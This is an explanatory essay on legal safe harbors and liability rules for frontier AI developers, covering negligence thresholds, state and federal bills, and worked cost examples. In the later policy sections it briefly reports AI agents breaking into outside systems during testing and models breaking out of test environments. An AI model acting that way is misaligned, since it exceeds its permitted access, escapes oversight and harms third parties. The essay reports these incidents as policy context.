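# Safe Harbors for Reasonable Judgments in AI Safety Decisions

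## What a safe harbor for reasonable judgment is

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a person or company from liability if they meet stated conditions. In a reasonableness safe harbor, the condition is that a judgment was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Some AI laws and bills contain such protections for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies often have to decide whether a model is safe enough before anyone has good evidence either way.

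Suppose a company is testing whether its new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The model does well on expert-level questions about viruses. But growing a pathogen takes more than answering questions, and the testers cannot tell whether the model's help would make a real difference to a person with no laboratory training. The company must release the model, delay it while the testers run slower and more expensive studies, or release it with added safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests.

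Several major developers were in roughly this position in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they released new systems with additional safeguards after failing to rule out that the systems could help novices develop weapons. It remains uncertain whether the danger was real, and some experts think a novice would still struggle to get equipment, obtain controlled materials and carry out the procedures. Delaying a release also has drawbacks, since some of the capabilities that a weapon maker could misuse help medical researchers.

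### What happens without a safe harbor

If the company releases the model and somebody uses it in an attack, the injured would sue under tort law, which lets people seek compensation for wrongful harm, unless a legislature has provided otherwise. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming other people or their property. Even without a contract, a developer owes this duty to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk. That includes third parties, who never dealt with the company and would be nearly all of the victims in a biological attack.

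Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces the standard American formulation, from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which names three main factors: how likely harm foreseeably was, how severe it would be, and how burdensome the precautions were. In the example, the potential harm is enormous, and the company can estimate the burden of waiting or adding filters. But its testers failed to establish the likelihood of harm, so the two sides would argue most about the factor on which they have the least evidence.

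The claimant bears the burden of proof throughout and must show that the developer owed a duty, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that there was an injury. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* explains that judges decide whether a duty exists and what standard of care applies. The jury usually decides whether the defendant met that standard.

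Causation would be hard to prove here. The claimant would need to show that the model's help mattered to the attacker, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that victims of AI-assisted wrongdoing may never learn that AI was involved. Courts also tend not to hold a defendant responsible for a third party's misuse that the defendant could not have foreseen. But the developer would struggle to make that argument, because a test report in which its own staff could not rule out the misuse is good evidence that it foresaw the possibility.

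### The ladder from strict liability to recklessness

Courts and legislatures can set different thresholds for liability. The lowest is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it caused however careful it was. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* gives using dynamite as a standard case, and van der Merwe and colleagues add keeping wild animals. Courts could conceivably treat frontier AI the same way, but they are slow to extend strict liability to new activities. Product liability, which is partly strict, is a more likely route, but American states have not settled whether software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

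Gross negligence is the level of fault above negligence. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025), a model jury instruction, defines it as taking no care at all, or falling extremely far short of how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The Massachusetts equivalent, Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Gross Negligence*, describes the difference from negligence as a matter of degree and suggests that jurors consider whether the defendant took an obvious risk where carelessness could be fatal, persisted in clearly negligent conduct, or was impatient with reasonable precautions. Critics have long complained that the term has little content, and one treatise that California courts still quote reports that many judges were dissatisfied with it for that reason.

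According to *Recklessness in Tort* (2024), recklessness is worse than gross negligence in some areas of law and always short of full intent. Its core meaning is consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Recklessness* (2022) says recklessness differs in kind from negligence, and requires the claimant to prove, among other things, that the conduct made serious injury or death highly likely. This definition is a little wider than the core meaning, since jurors may also find recklessness where the defendant overlooked a danger that would have been obvious to a reasonable company.

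The threshold for liability matters a great deal to the company with the inconclusive tests. Under strict liability, it pays even if releasing the model was the best possible decision. Under negligence, it pays if jurors think a careful company would have waited or added safeguards. Under gross negligence, it probably pays only for something like skipping the tests or ignoring its own rules. To establish recklessness in Massachusetts, a claimant would have to show that grave harm was highly likely, and inconclusive tests do not show that. A safe harbor that excludes only recklessness would therefore protect almost any release made on truly inconclusive evidence, including some careless ones.

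The line between negligence and gross negligence can depend on the potential harm. Massachusetts jurors are to consider that greater potential harm requires greater care. If the conduct was likely to cause death or very serious injury, they may find gross negligence in what would otherwise be a simple lapse. A gross negligence threshold may therefore protect a developer less in a catastrophe than in a minor accident, although the parties would again dispute whether such harm was likely.

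### Four questions to ask of any safe harbor

Lawyers use the term constantly, but statutes seldom carry the label. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, found only a handful of United States Code sections with "safe harbor" in the title, against hundreds of hits in the annotations to the Code. A reader of an AI bill has to recognize a safe harbor by its parts, and four questions pick them out:

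- Who gets the protection? It might be the company, its directors, its employees or an outside auditor.
- Against whose claims? A rule that stops a regulator from imposing a fine may do nothing about a lawsuit by an injured person.
- On what condition? The protected person might have to act reasonably, follow a standard, or merely avoid recklessness.
- Who must prove the condition? If the developer has to raise the point and prove it, the safe harbor is an affirmative defense. If the court starts from the conclusion that the developer acted reasonably and the claimant may disprove it, the safe harbor is a rebuttable presumption.

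An American employer's use of E-Verify, a federal database of people eligible to work, shows how the questions apply. The law professor Susan Morse uses this example in Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025). The rule protects employers from government penalties as long as they checked the database when hiring, even if the employee later turns out to have been ineligible. The record of the check is the obvious proof. An employer who skips the check has not broken the law, but may need other evidence of eligibility, such as a green card.

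A safe harbor for reasonable judgment differs from legal protection for outside researchers who test models, which a number of commenters supported according to *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report by the NTIA, a US government agency. That protection covers the people who look for dangers and leaves the developer's own liability unchanged. A safe harbor for reasonable judgment also differs from the antitrust exemption that AI companies have sought for a coordinated slowdown, the subject of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That exemption would protect the companies from competition law but not from claims by injured people.

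### Following a procedure, or judging well

E-Verify is a compliance safe harbor, which protects someone who followed a listed procedure, standard or approval process. An AI version might protect a developer that ran a specified set of biological tests and carried out the steps in its frontier AI framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The company could know before release whether it qualified. But it might qualify even if its model did something alarming in a test that wasn't on the list. Under a reasonableness safe harbor, the alarming result would be taken into account. The company would have less certainty, though, because it would learn whether its judgment was reasonable only when somebody with authority ruled on it.

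The clear line also attracts people who don't need it. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, describes how Texas told school districts in 2004 that auditors would not flag special education enrollment of up to 8.5% of students. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. Morse calls the damage to people outside the line "collateral harm". The parallel for AI is inexact because the Texas districts were avoiding an audit, not a damages claim, but a developer with a list of approved tests has a similar reason to run only those.

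By default, compliance with safety regulations carries less weight. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat it as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, and advise legislatures to be careful before making it a complete defense.

Protection for statements is also separate from protection for conduct. Suppose the company in the example publishes a risk assessment concluding that its filters are good enough, and the filters fail. A safe harbor for statements would protect the company against claims by regulators or investors that the assessment was false or misleading. It would not stop a suit by the victims' families, who were hurt by the release, and most of whom will never have read the assessment. To stop that suit, the company would need a safe harbor for conduct, which would cover the decision to release but might not cover the published assessment.

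### Why "reasonable" is an odd condition

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so a developer that took reasonable care already wins a negligence case. It is hard to see what a legislature adds by promising to protect developers that acted reasonably. According to an article in the magazine Noema, a developer that does the standard fine-tuning, adversarial testing and evaluations is unlikely to be liable when someone breaks through the safeguards and runs a huge scam, probably even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. The article may slightly overstate this protection, because American courts can find that a whole industry's common practice falls short, but the general point stands.

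In a negligence case, a reasonableness safe harbor adds something only if it changes who decides, when, on what evidence, or how bad a mistake has to be to create liability.

Changing who decides whether a company took reasonable care usually means taking the question away from jurors. Fathom, an AI governance organization, finds it troubling that judges and juries without expertise settle this question in such a technical field. A legislature could give it to a regulator or a panel of specialists, or tell judges to defer to the company's own process. But Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many courts in many states are harder for industry to lobby than one agency, and that a court can consider each case on its merits where fixed rules have fallen behind the technology.

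The timing of a safe harbor's protection matters because a company that is in the right may still pay to settle. A tort claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before then. A safe harbor that let a judge dismiss the case early would change what the developer pays to settle, even if it changed no verdict. Reasonableness is poorly suited to early dismissal because it depends on the facts and usually goes to a jury. Even gross negligence is generally a question of fact, although California judges can rule for the defendant before trial if the claimant's evidence is weak. A legislature that wants early dismissal needs a condition a judge can check from documents, which favors a compliance test.

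The legislature could limit the evidence to what the developer knew or could have found out before release. Negligence law already looks to foreseeable harm, but jurors know that the attack happened, and hindsight bias is hard to correct with jury instructions. The legislature could also change the burden of proof by presuming that the developer acted reasonably. Ramakrishnan argues that injured people may struggle to find expert witnesses, because so many specialists have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. If that is right, the presumption could decide many cases because the claimant lacks the means to rebut it. Ramakrishnan instead proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, the claimant should reach the jury without any further proof of carelessness. A more aggressive version would make the developer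 prove that it took care.

The last option is to make the developer liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. A statute that does this may still refer to reasonable judgment, but it also protects some unreasonable judgments. California has many laws of this kind for emergencies. Nurses, firefighters, poison control staff and people trained in CPR who help in good faith are not liable unless they were grossly negligent. They have seconds or minutes to act, and often no choice about being there. A developer deciding whether to release a model faces pressure from competitors but can usually wait, so forgiving its ordinary mistakes requires a justification other than lack of time. Of the four changes, only this one openly protects a developer even when everyone agrees it was careless, and it leaves the people injured by that carelessness to bear their own losses.

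## The safe harbors offered to AI developers in laws and bills

Two states, California and Texas, have laws in force that protect AI developers who behaved sensibly from penalties the state's attorney general might seek, but neither law stops an injured person from suing. Broader protection exists only in bills and proposals, and most of the federal bills from the second half of 2026 would either leave ordinary lawsuits unaffected or make them easier for plaintiffs to win.

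The table covers three of the four questions for the main laws and bills that offer some protection. The fourth, who must prove that the condition is met, needs more explanation because the drafters mostly left it open.

| Text | Who gets the protection? | Against whose claims? | On what condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (law, 2025) | Frontier developers | The state attorney general's, over false statements about catastrophic risk | The statement was reasonable and made in good faith |
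| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version (federal bill) | Frontier developers | Federal and some state attorneys general's, over false statements in a required report | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version (federal bill) | Licensed private auditors | Those of people harmed by models the auditors assessed | No willful misconduct |
| Illinois SB 3444 (bill, 2026) | Frontier developers | Anyone's, over the largest harms | No intent or recklessness, and published safety documents |
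| RISE Act (federal bill, 2025) | Developers of AI tools that professionals use | Those of people harmed when a professional relied on the tool | Published documentation, and no recklessness |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (law, 2025) | Developers and businesses that use AI | The state attorney general's, over violations of the act | The company found the violation itself, for example through a review under a recognized risk framework |

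### California protects honest statements

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that would have regulated the largest models directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a working group to propose an alternative. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators near the end of the session, the new bill takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noticed that New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill also moved away from liability, and attributed this partly to the fight over SB 1047.

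SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. Every frontier developer must also publish a report with each new model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. The key provision for safe harbors, subdivision (e) of *California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack, 2025), bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans such statements by large developers about whether they are following their own frameworks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

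The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. In other words, the company's people must have believed the statement and had grounds to believe it. Suppose the company with the inconclusive biology tests publishes a report stating that its filters block dangerous requests, and a researcher gets around them in an afternoon. The exception covers the report if the company had tested the filters thoroughly and believed the results. The report would not be reasonable if the staff sincerely believed it but had run no tests, and it would not be in good faith if they had good test results but privately knew of a way around the filters. This two-part test closely resembles an older securities rule for company forecasts.

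The exception matters because the ban covers much more than formal reports, including claims about catastrophic risk in press releases and testimony to legislators. Without the exception, a company with inconclusive evidence would take a legal risk by describing it at all, since the company might turn out to be wrong whether it called the model safe or dangerous. The legally safest course would be to publish only what the law required, as vaguely as possible.

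Legislators added the exception late. The committee's analysis lists it among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing independent audits. The developer Anthropic and a coalition of civil society, labor and AI safety groups supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. According to the analysis, some groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes.

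The section does not assign the burden of proof. The statute is written as a ban followed by an exception, and courts often require the party relying on an exception to prove it. But the committee's analysis treats the exception as part of the definition of a "materially false or misleading statement," so that the term does not cover a reasonable statement made in good faith. On that reading, the attorney general would have to prove that the statement was unreasonable or dishonest. This matters when the evidence is thin, because the party with the burden loses if neither side can establish what the company had good reason to believe.

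The exception covers only the ban on false statements. Large developers must also "implement" and "comply with" their own frameworks, and that duty has no exception for reasonable departures. If a framework promises an outside evaluation before every release and the company skips one for a good reason, the company has broken the law. A developer can amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also avoid the problem by making few firm promises in its framework, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard that would prevent this.

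### The federal version of the exception

In July 2026, six House members from both parties introduced a federal counterpart, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require developers to publish frameworks and reports much like those California requires, and section 4(e) contains almost the same exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of a broader framework called the Great American AI Act.

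The ban itself is much narrower. It covers only the report that a developer publishes with a new model, and only the subjects that the report must address, so it would not apply to a press release. It also applies only if the developer "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or creates a false impression. A company that carelessly published a wrong risk assessment would therefore not violate section 4(e) and would not need the exception.

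The exception therefore protects very few statements, because a developer can rarely make a statement it knows to be inaccurate while acting reasonably and in good faith. It might protect a company that deliberately keeps its description of a safeguard vague so that attackers cannot learn from it, but the bill already lets developers redact reports to protect their safety measures or public safety. The drafters may have copied California's exception without noticing that the word "knowingly" already protects most of the statements the exception would cover.

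Penalties, however, could be far larger, at up to $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues is a separate violation. If a court treated an uncorrected report as a continuing violation, a month's delay in fixing it could cost $30 million. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive incident reports.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve generally applicable laws. Negligence law is generally applicable, so victims of a biological attack could still sue. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state statutes the bill targeted. The federal bill's narrow ban on false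 statements would probably have replaced SB 53's broader one.

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, objected to this trade in the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state AI laws so broadly.

The July bill's shield for conduct protects auditors rather than developers. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private auditor, to assess whether they were adequately controlling catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), these auditors would have broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except for claims that their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity would cover an auditor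 that carelessly approved a dangerous model.

One argument for this immunity is that few organizations might take the work without it, because an auditor earns a fee but could face claims for a disaster many times larger than its whole business. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to revoke an auditor's license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. That gives auditors a reason to be careful, though it would not help people who had already been harmed.

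Auditors would apply a kind of reasonableness test. Under the bill, risk control is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Jurors do similar weighing in a negligence case, but here specialists would do it, at least every six months instead of after a disaster. A favorable assessment would not protect the developer from liability under the bill. The developer could show it to a jury, but the jury could disagree.

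LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since released a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. The lead Republican, Jay Obernolte, had not formally joined it, but Trahan was still talking to him.

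### Illinois and the largest harms

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offered the broadest protection for a developer's conduct. It provided that a frontier developer that had published certain safety documents "shall not be held liable for critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model had caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to result from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The protection covered only the developer, not a smaller company that built a product on the model. It applied to claims by anyone, including injured people who had never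 dealt with the developer, although a state can remove only liability under its own law.

The size threshold makes it harder for victims to win a lawsuit when more people are hurt. If a biological attack seriously injured 99 people, they could sue the developer for ordinary negligence. If it injured 100, they would have to show recklessness or find a defect in the developer's paperwork. Negligence law, by contrast, requires more care when the potential harm is greater. The bill would therefore give developers the least legal reason to be careful about the harms its title suggests it was meant to prevent.

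Because inconclusive tests rarely prove recklessness, a developer could also keep its protection after a release that every expert witness condemned as careless.

The other conditions were procedural. Before release, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it. At release, it had to publish a transparency report summarizing its assessments and what it had done about the risks they identified. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing procedures, risk thresholds and security. It had to describe whether and how the company would use outside assessors, so a company that used none could comply by saying so. Nobody had to review the protocol or find it adequate. SB 3444 was therefore a compliance safe harbor in which each developer wrote its own standard, and the only outside limit was recklessness.

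Some of the wording weakened the conditions further. The developer had to follow its protocol "prior to the release", so it could stop monitoring the model the day after release without failing that condition, although neglecting obvious warnings might amount to recklessness. It could also skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The shield depended on a reasonable judgment only in this exemption, where the judgment determined whether the developer had to produce the documents.

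Developers could also qualify without meeting the publication conditions directly. The bill would deem a developer compliant if it had a substantially similar protocol and did either of the following:

- It agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice.
- It made an agreement with a federal agency that gave the agency access to its models, helped the agency evaluate them for risks such as cyberattacks, and let the government release information about evaluations of public models. The developer would also have to certify this agreement to the state attorney general.

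A separate clause treated a developer as compliant if it followed another state's substantially similar framework. None of these routes required the developer to pass an evaluation. An agreement with a federal agency would still count even if the agency tested a model and reported that it was alarming. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, so either could probably have used the European route without changing its practices.

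The wording of these routes is also seriously ambiguous. A developer that used one would be "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains the recklessness condition as well as the publication conditions. Read literally, the bill might protect even a reckless developer that had a federal agreement. The official synopsis separates the recklessness condition from the publication requirements, and a court would probably read the bill the same way. But victims would have to litigate the point, and a developer facing a billion-dollar claim could afford to argue it at length.

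OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that the bill focused on the most serious harms from the most advanced systems and moved toward consistent national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. The bill's structure fits that argument, since it accepts compliance with federal, European or other states' rules and would lapse entirely if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. A company operating in many jurisdictions has good reason to want one set of obligations, and this kind of shield rewards it for accepting them.

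Critics objected that the bill removed the main penalty for carelessness in exchange for documents that leading developers were already publishing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a think tank's assessment of a blueprint for federal rules, makes a more general version of this objection. It treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations. Without that liability, a company could publish a protocol, follow it badly and pay only a regulator's fine. The institute also acknowledges that the blueprint states liability only as a single principle, which weakens its case. Somebody still has to turn that principle into a workable standard, mainly by choosing between negligence, gross negligence and strict liability.

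SB 3444 never reached a floor vote. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on February 4, and the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times. On May 22 it went back to the Assignments Committee, where the Senate holds stalled bills (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Model Safety*, 2026).

In July the governor signed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which Trahan's office groups with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a closely related frontier safety law. SB 315 imposes duties on developers without granting them the immunity proposed in SB 3444. Illinois legislators considered both bills within a single year and enacted only SB 315.

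### Protection in exchange for outside supervision

SB 3444 let developers write their own standards. A stricter safe harbor would protect them only if an independent body approved their practices. In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House that year, proposed that the government license private organizations to write and enforce AI safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join one, and a developer that joined and kept its certification would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

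Ball argues that legislatures write rules slowly, so the technology may have changed by the time the rules take effect, and that courts rule only after somebody has suffered harm, with judges who lack specialist training. A specialist private body, by contrast, could revise its standards as the evidence changed, and several such bodies could try different methods. The government would oversee them and could revoke the license of a lax one.

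The main objection is that developers would choose which organization supervised them and would presumably pay it, so an organization that demanded expensive tests might lose business to one that did not. Revoking licenses would help only if the government could recognize lax supervision before a catastrophe, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to draw from the private sector. Immunity for certified developers would also remove lawsuits that might reveal poor supervision to outsiders.

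California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have put a similar plan into law. The attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. Fathom, the group that doubts whether juries can settle these questions, promoted the idea. Under such a law, an expert organization would review the evidence from the company with the inconclusive biology tests before release, and the company would know then whether it had protection.

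The federal bills of 2026 include private supervisors but not immunity for developers. Hashim and colleagues report that both the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill by Adam Schiff that would require approval before a company released an advanced model, rely on independent verification organizations. Developers covered by the bills would have to accept this supervision. A White House task force has also set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. This undercuts the case for Ball's bargain, since a government that can require audits does not need to offer protection from lawsuits in exchange. Developers might still argue that they would be franker with auditors whose findings could not later help a plaintiff, but a confidentiality rule much narrower than immunity could address that.

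Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers of AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use in serving clients. If a doctor relied on such a tool and a patient was harmed, the developer would be immune from liability as long as it had published documents describing how the model worked, what instructions shaped its behavior and where it tended to fail. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud or willful misconduct. The professional would remain responsible for using the tool with proper care.

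The reasoning is that trained professionals are well placed to catch a tool's mistakes, but only if the developer discloses the tool's limits. The publication requirement therefore has a purpose that it lacked in SB 3444, where victims of an attack would have had no use for the developer's documents. The RISE Act would not help the company in the running example, because no professional stands between a model and the victims of a biological weapon. Congress has not passed the act.

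Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, includes the only enacted protection in this group that refers to a recognized risk framework. Following a framework is not enough by itself, because the defense applies only if a company discovers its own violation. One accepted way to do that is through an internal review while substantially complying with the generative AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, or with a comparable framework.

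Texas's defense also removes little liability. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which mostly bans building or using AI with the intent to do certain things, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or others. A developer that released a model after inconclusive tests would not have intended any of these things, so it would rarely need the defense. The defense would not apply if someone harmed by the model sued for negligence, although the developer could still present its compliance with the framework as evidence of care.

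### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

Other legislators have the opposite complaint, that injured people have too little chance against AI companies. Several of their bills resolve uncertainties in tort law in the injured person's favor.

It is unclear whether AI counts as a product. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle the question. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley says parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asks why AI should be different. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer. Product liability could still leave room for reasonable judgment, because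 American courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonably available. A developer could therefore argue that extra filters would have done little.

Another uncertainty is whether a developer owes any duty to people whom its customers harm. A judge could rule that it does not and end the case before a jury heard any evidence. A statutory duty of care would prevent such a ruling. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes one in the Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026 that would require developers and businesses using AI to prevent foreseeable harm. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described another draft under negotiation in the Senate, which combined a duty of care with power to block unsafe models and would override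 state AI laws. Under either draft, developers that acted reasonably would still have a defense without a separate safe harbor, because the duty is to take care.

By autumn 2026 legislators were worried more specifically about hacking by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed new incidents in which their agents broke into outside systems during testing. Government websites were among the targets. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had responded with a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

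Less than a week later, Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes its purpose as helping people harmed by AI win damages from developers. Trahan had co-written the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which left victims of a catastrophe with their existing remedies under tort law.

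Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy sponsor the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three main frontier AI bills with a formal sponsor from each party. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself" and points out that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy argues that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use, and says the bill would provide clear rules.

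Hashim and colleagues call the draft's liability rule ambitious because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On that description, a victim would not have to prove carelessness, which would make the rule close to strict liability. The bill would also have government evaluators test models inside the companies. If the final text makes no exception for models that passed, a developer could pass every government test and still be liable for its model's actions. Under the Illinois bill, merely agreeing to government testing could have helped a developer avoid liability.

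The scope of the SAFE AI Act depends on the word "unintended". A model that breaks out of a test and attacks a stranger's computer has clearly done something its developer did not intend. A model that explains to a terrorist how to grow a pathogen has done what its user asked, though its developer may have tried to prevent it. Whether that is an unintended action depends on whose intention counts. If the Act covers only the first case, it conflicts less with Ball's proposal than it first appears to, because Ball's safe harbor covers misuse by customers. A legislature could, without contradiction, hold developers strictly liable for what their agents do unprompted and protect certified developers against claims over what criminals do with their models. SB 3444 would have shielded developers in both situations.

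Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that would make developers strictly liable. The usual argument for strict liability is that a company that profits from a dangerous activity should bear its costs, and that outsiders should not have to reconstruct the company's private decisions to prove it was careless. This argument is strongest where the evidence is inconclusive. The company commissioned the tests, chose when to stop them and holds the results, so a victim would have to prove unreasonableness mostly from the company's own records. The main reply is that strict liability gives developers no credit for careful judgment once harm occurs.

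The Trump administration has resisted much other regulation, but it has not taken the developers' side of this argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused any liability shield for AI companies in September 2026. Lau and colleagues describe a month of voluntary measures: OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to slow development, and leading executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump. Republican senators, however, blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that would have imposed binding rules.

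By early December none of the federal proposals had become law. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage. The pending bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

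## How the risk of a lawsuit changes a decision made under uncertainty

A liability shield has most of its effect before anyone gets hurt, while a developer is still deciding how much to spend on safety. Rough numbers can illustrate how each kind of shield would change that decision.

### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand defined negligence as leaving out a precaution whose burden, B, was less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. According to *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), the Hand formula became the standard description of reasonable care in legal treatises. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so in practice P means the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

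Suppose the company with the inconclusive biology tests can buy a safeguard for $40 million. The safeguard would lower the chance that the model contributes to a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. That reduces the expected loss by $80 million, so a careful company would buy it.

But the company doesn't know that the risk is 1%. If the safeguard removes four-fifths of whatever risk there is, it is worth buying as long as the initial risk is above 0.5%. Experts looking at the same inconclusive tests could put the risk on either side of that figure, and so could jurors. The company can only guess its odds in court. Suppose that after a disaster, a court would be 50% likely to find it negligent without the safeguard and 20% likely with it, since some jurors would think it should have done even more.

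A company that cares only about money would then compare its average costs:

- Without the safeguard, it expects to pay 1% × 50% × $10 billion, or $50 million.
- With the safeguard, it expects to pay $40 million plus 0.2% × 20% × $10 billion, or $44 million.

The company buys the safeguard because doing so saves it $6 million, while society gains $40 million. A small change could reverse the decision. For example, victims may struggle to prove that the model's help mattered to an attacker. If they could prove it only half the time, the company would expect to pay $25 million without the safeguard and $42 million with it, so it would release the model without the safeguard.

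### The same decision under other rules

The table reruns the example with a different liability rule, or with a company that has less money.

| Situation | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Negligence | $50 million | $44 million | Yes |
| Liability only for recklessness | $5 million | At least $40 million | No |
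| Negligence, with a shield for companies that buy the safeguard | $50 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Negligence, but the company has only $2 billion | $10 million | $40.8 million | No |

The recklessness row uses a 5% chance that a court would find the company reckless for leaving out the safeguard. That may be too high when the tests are inconclusive. The company saves $35 million by leaving the safeguard out, although everyone else is worse off. Illinois's SB 3444 would have made recklessness the threshold for liability for the largest harms.

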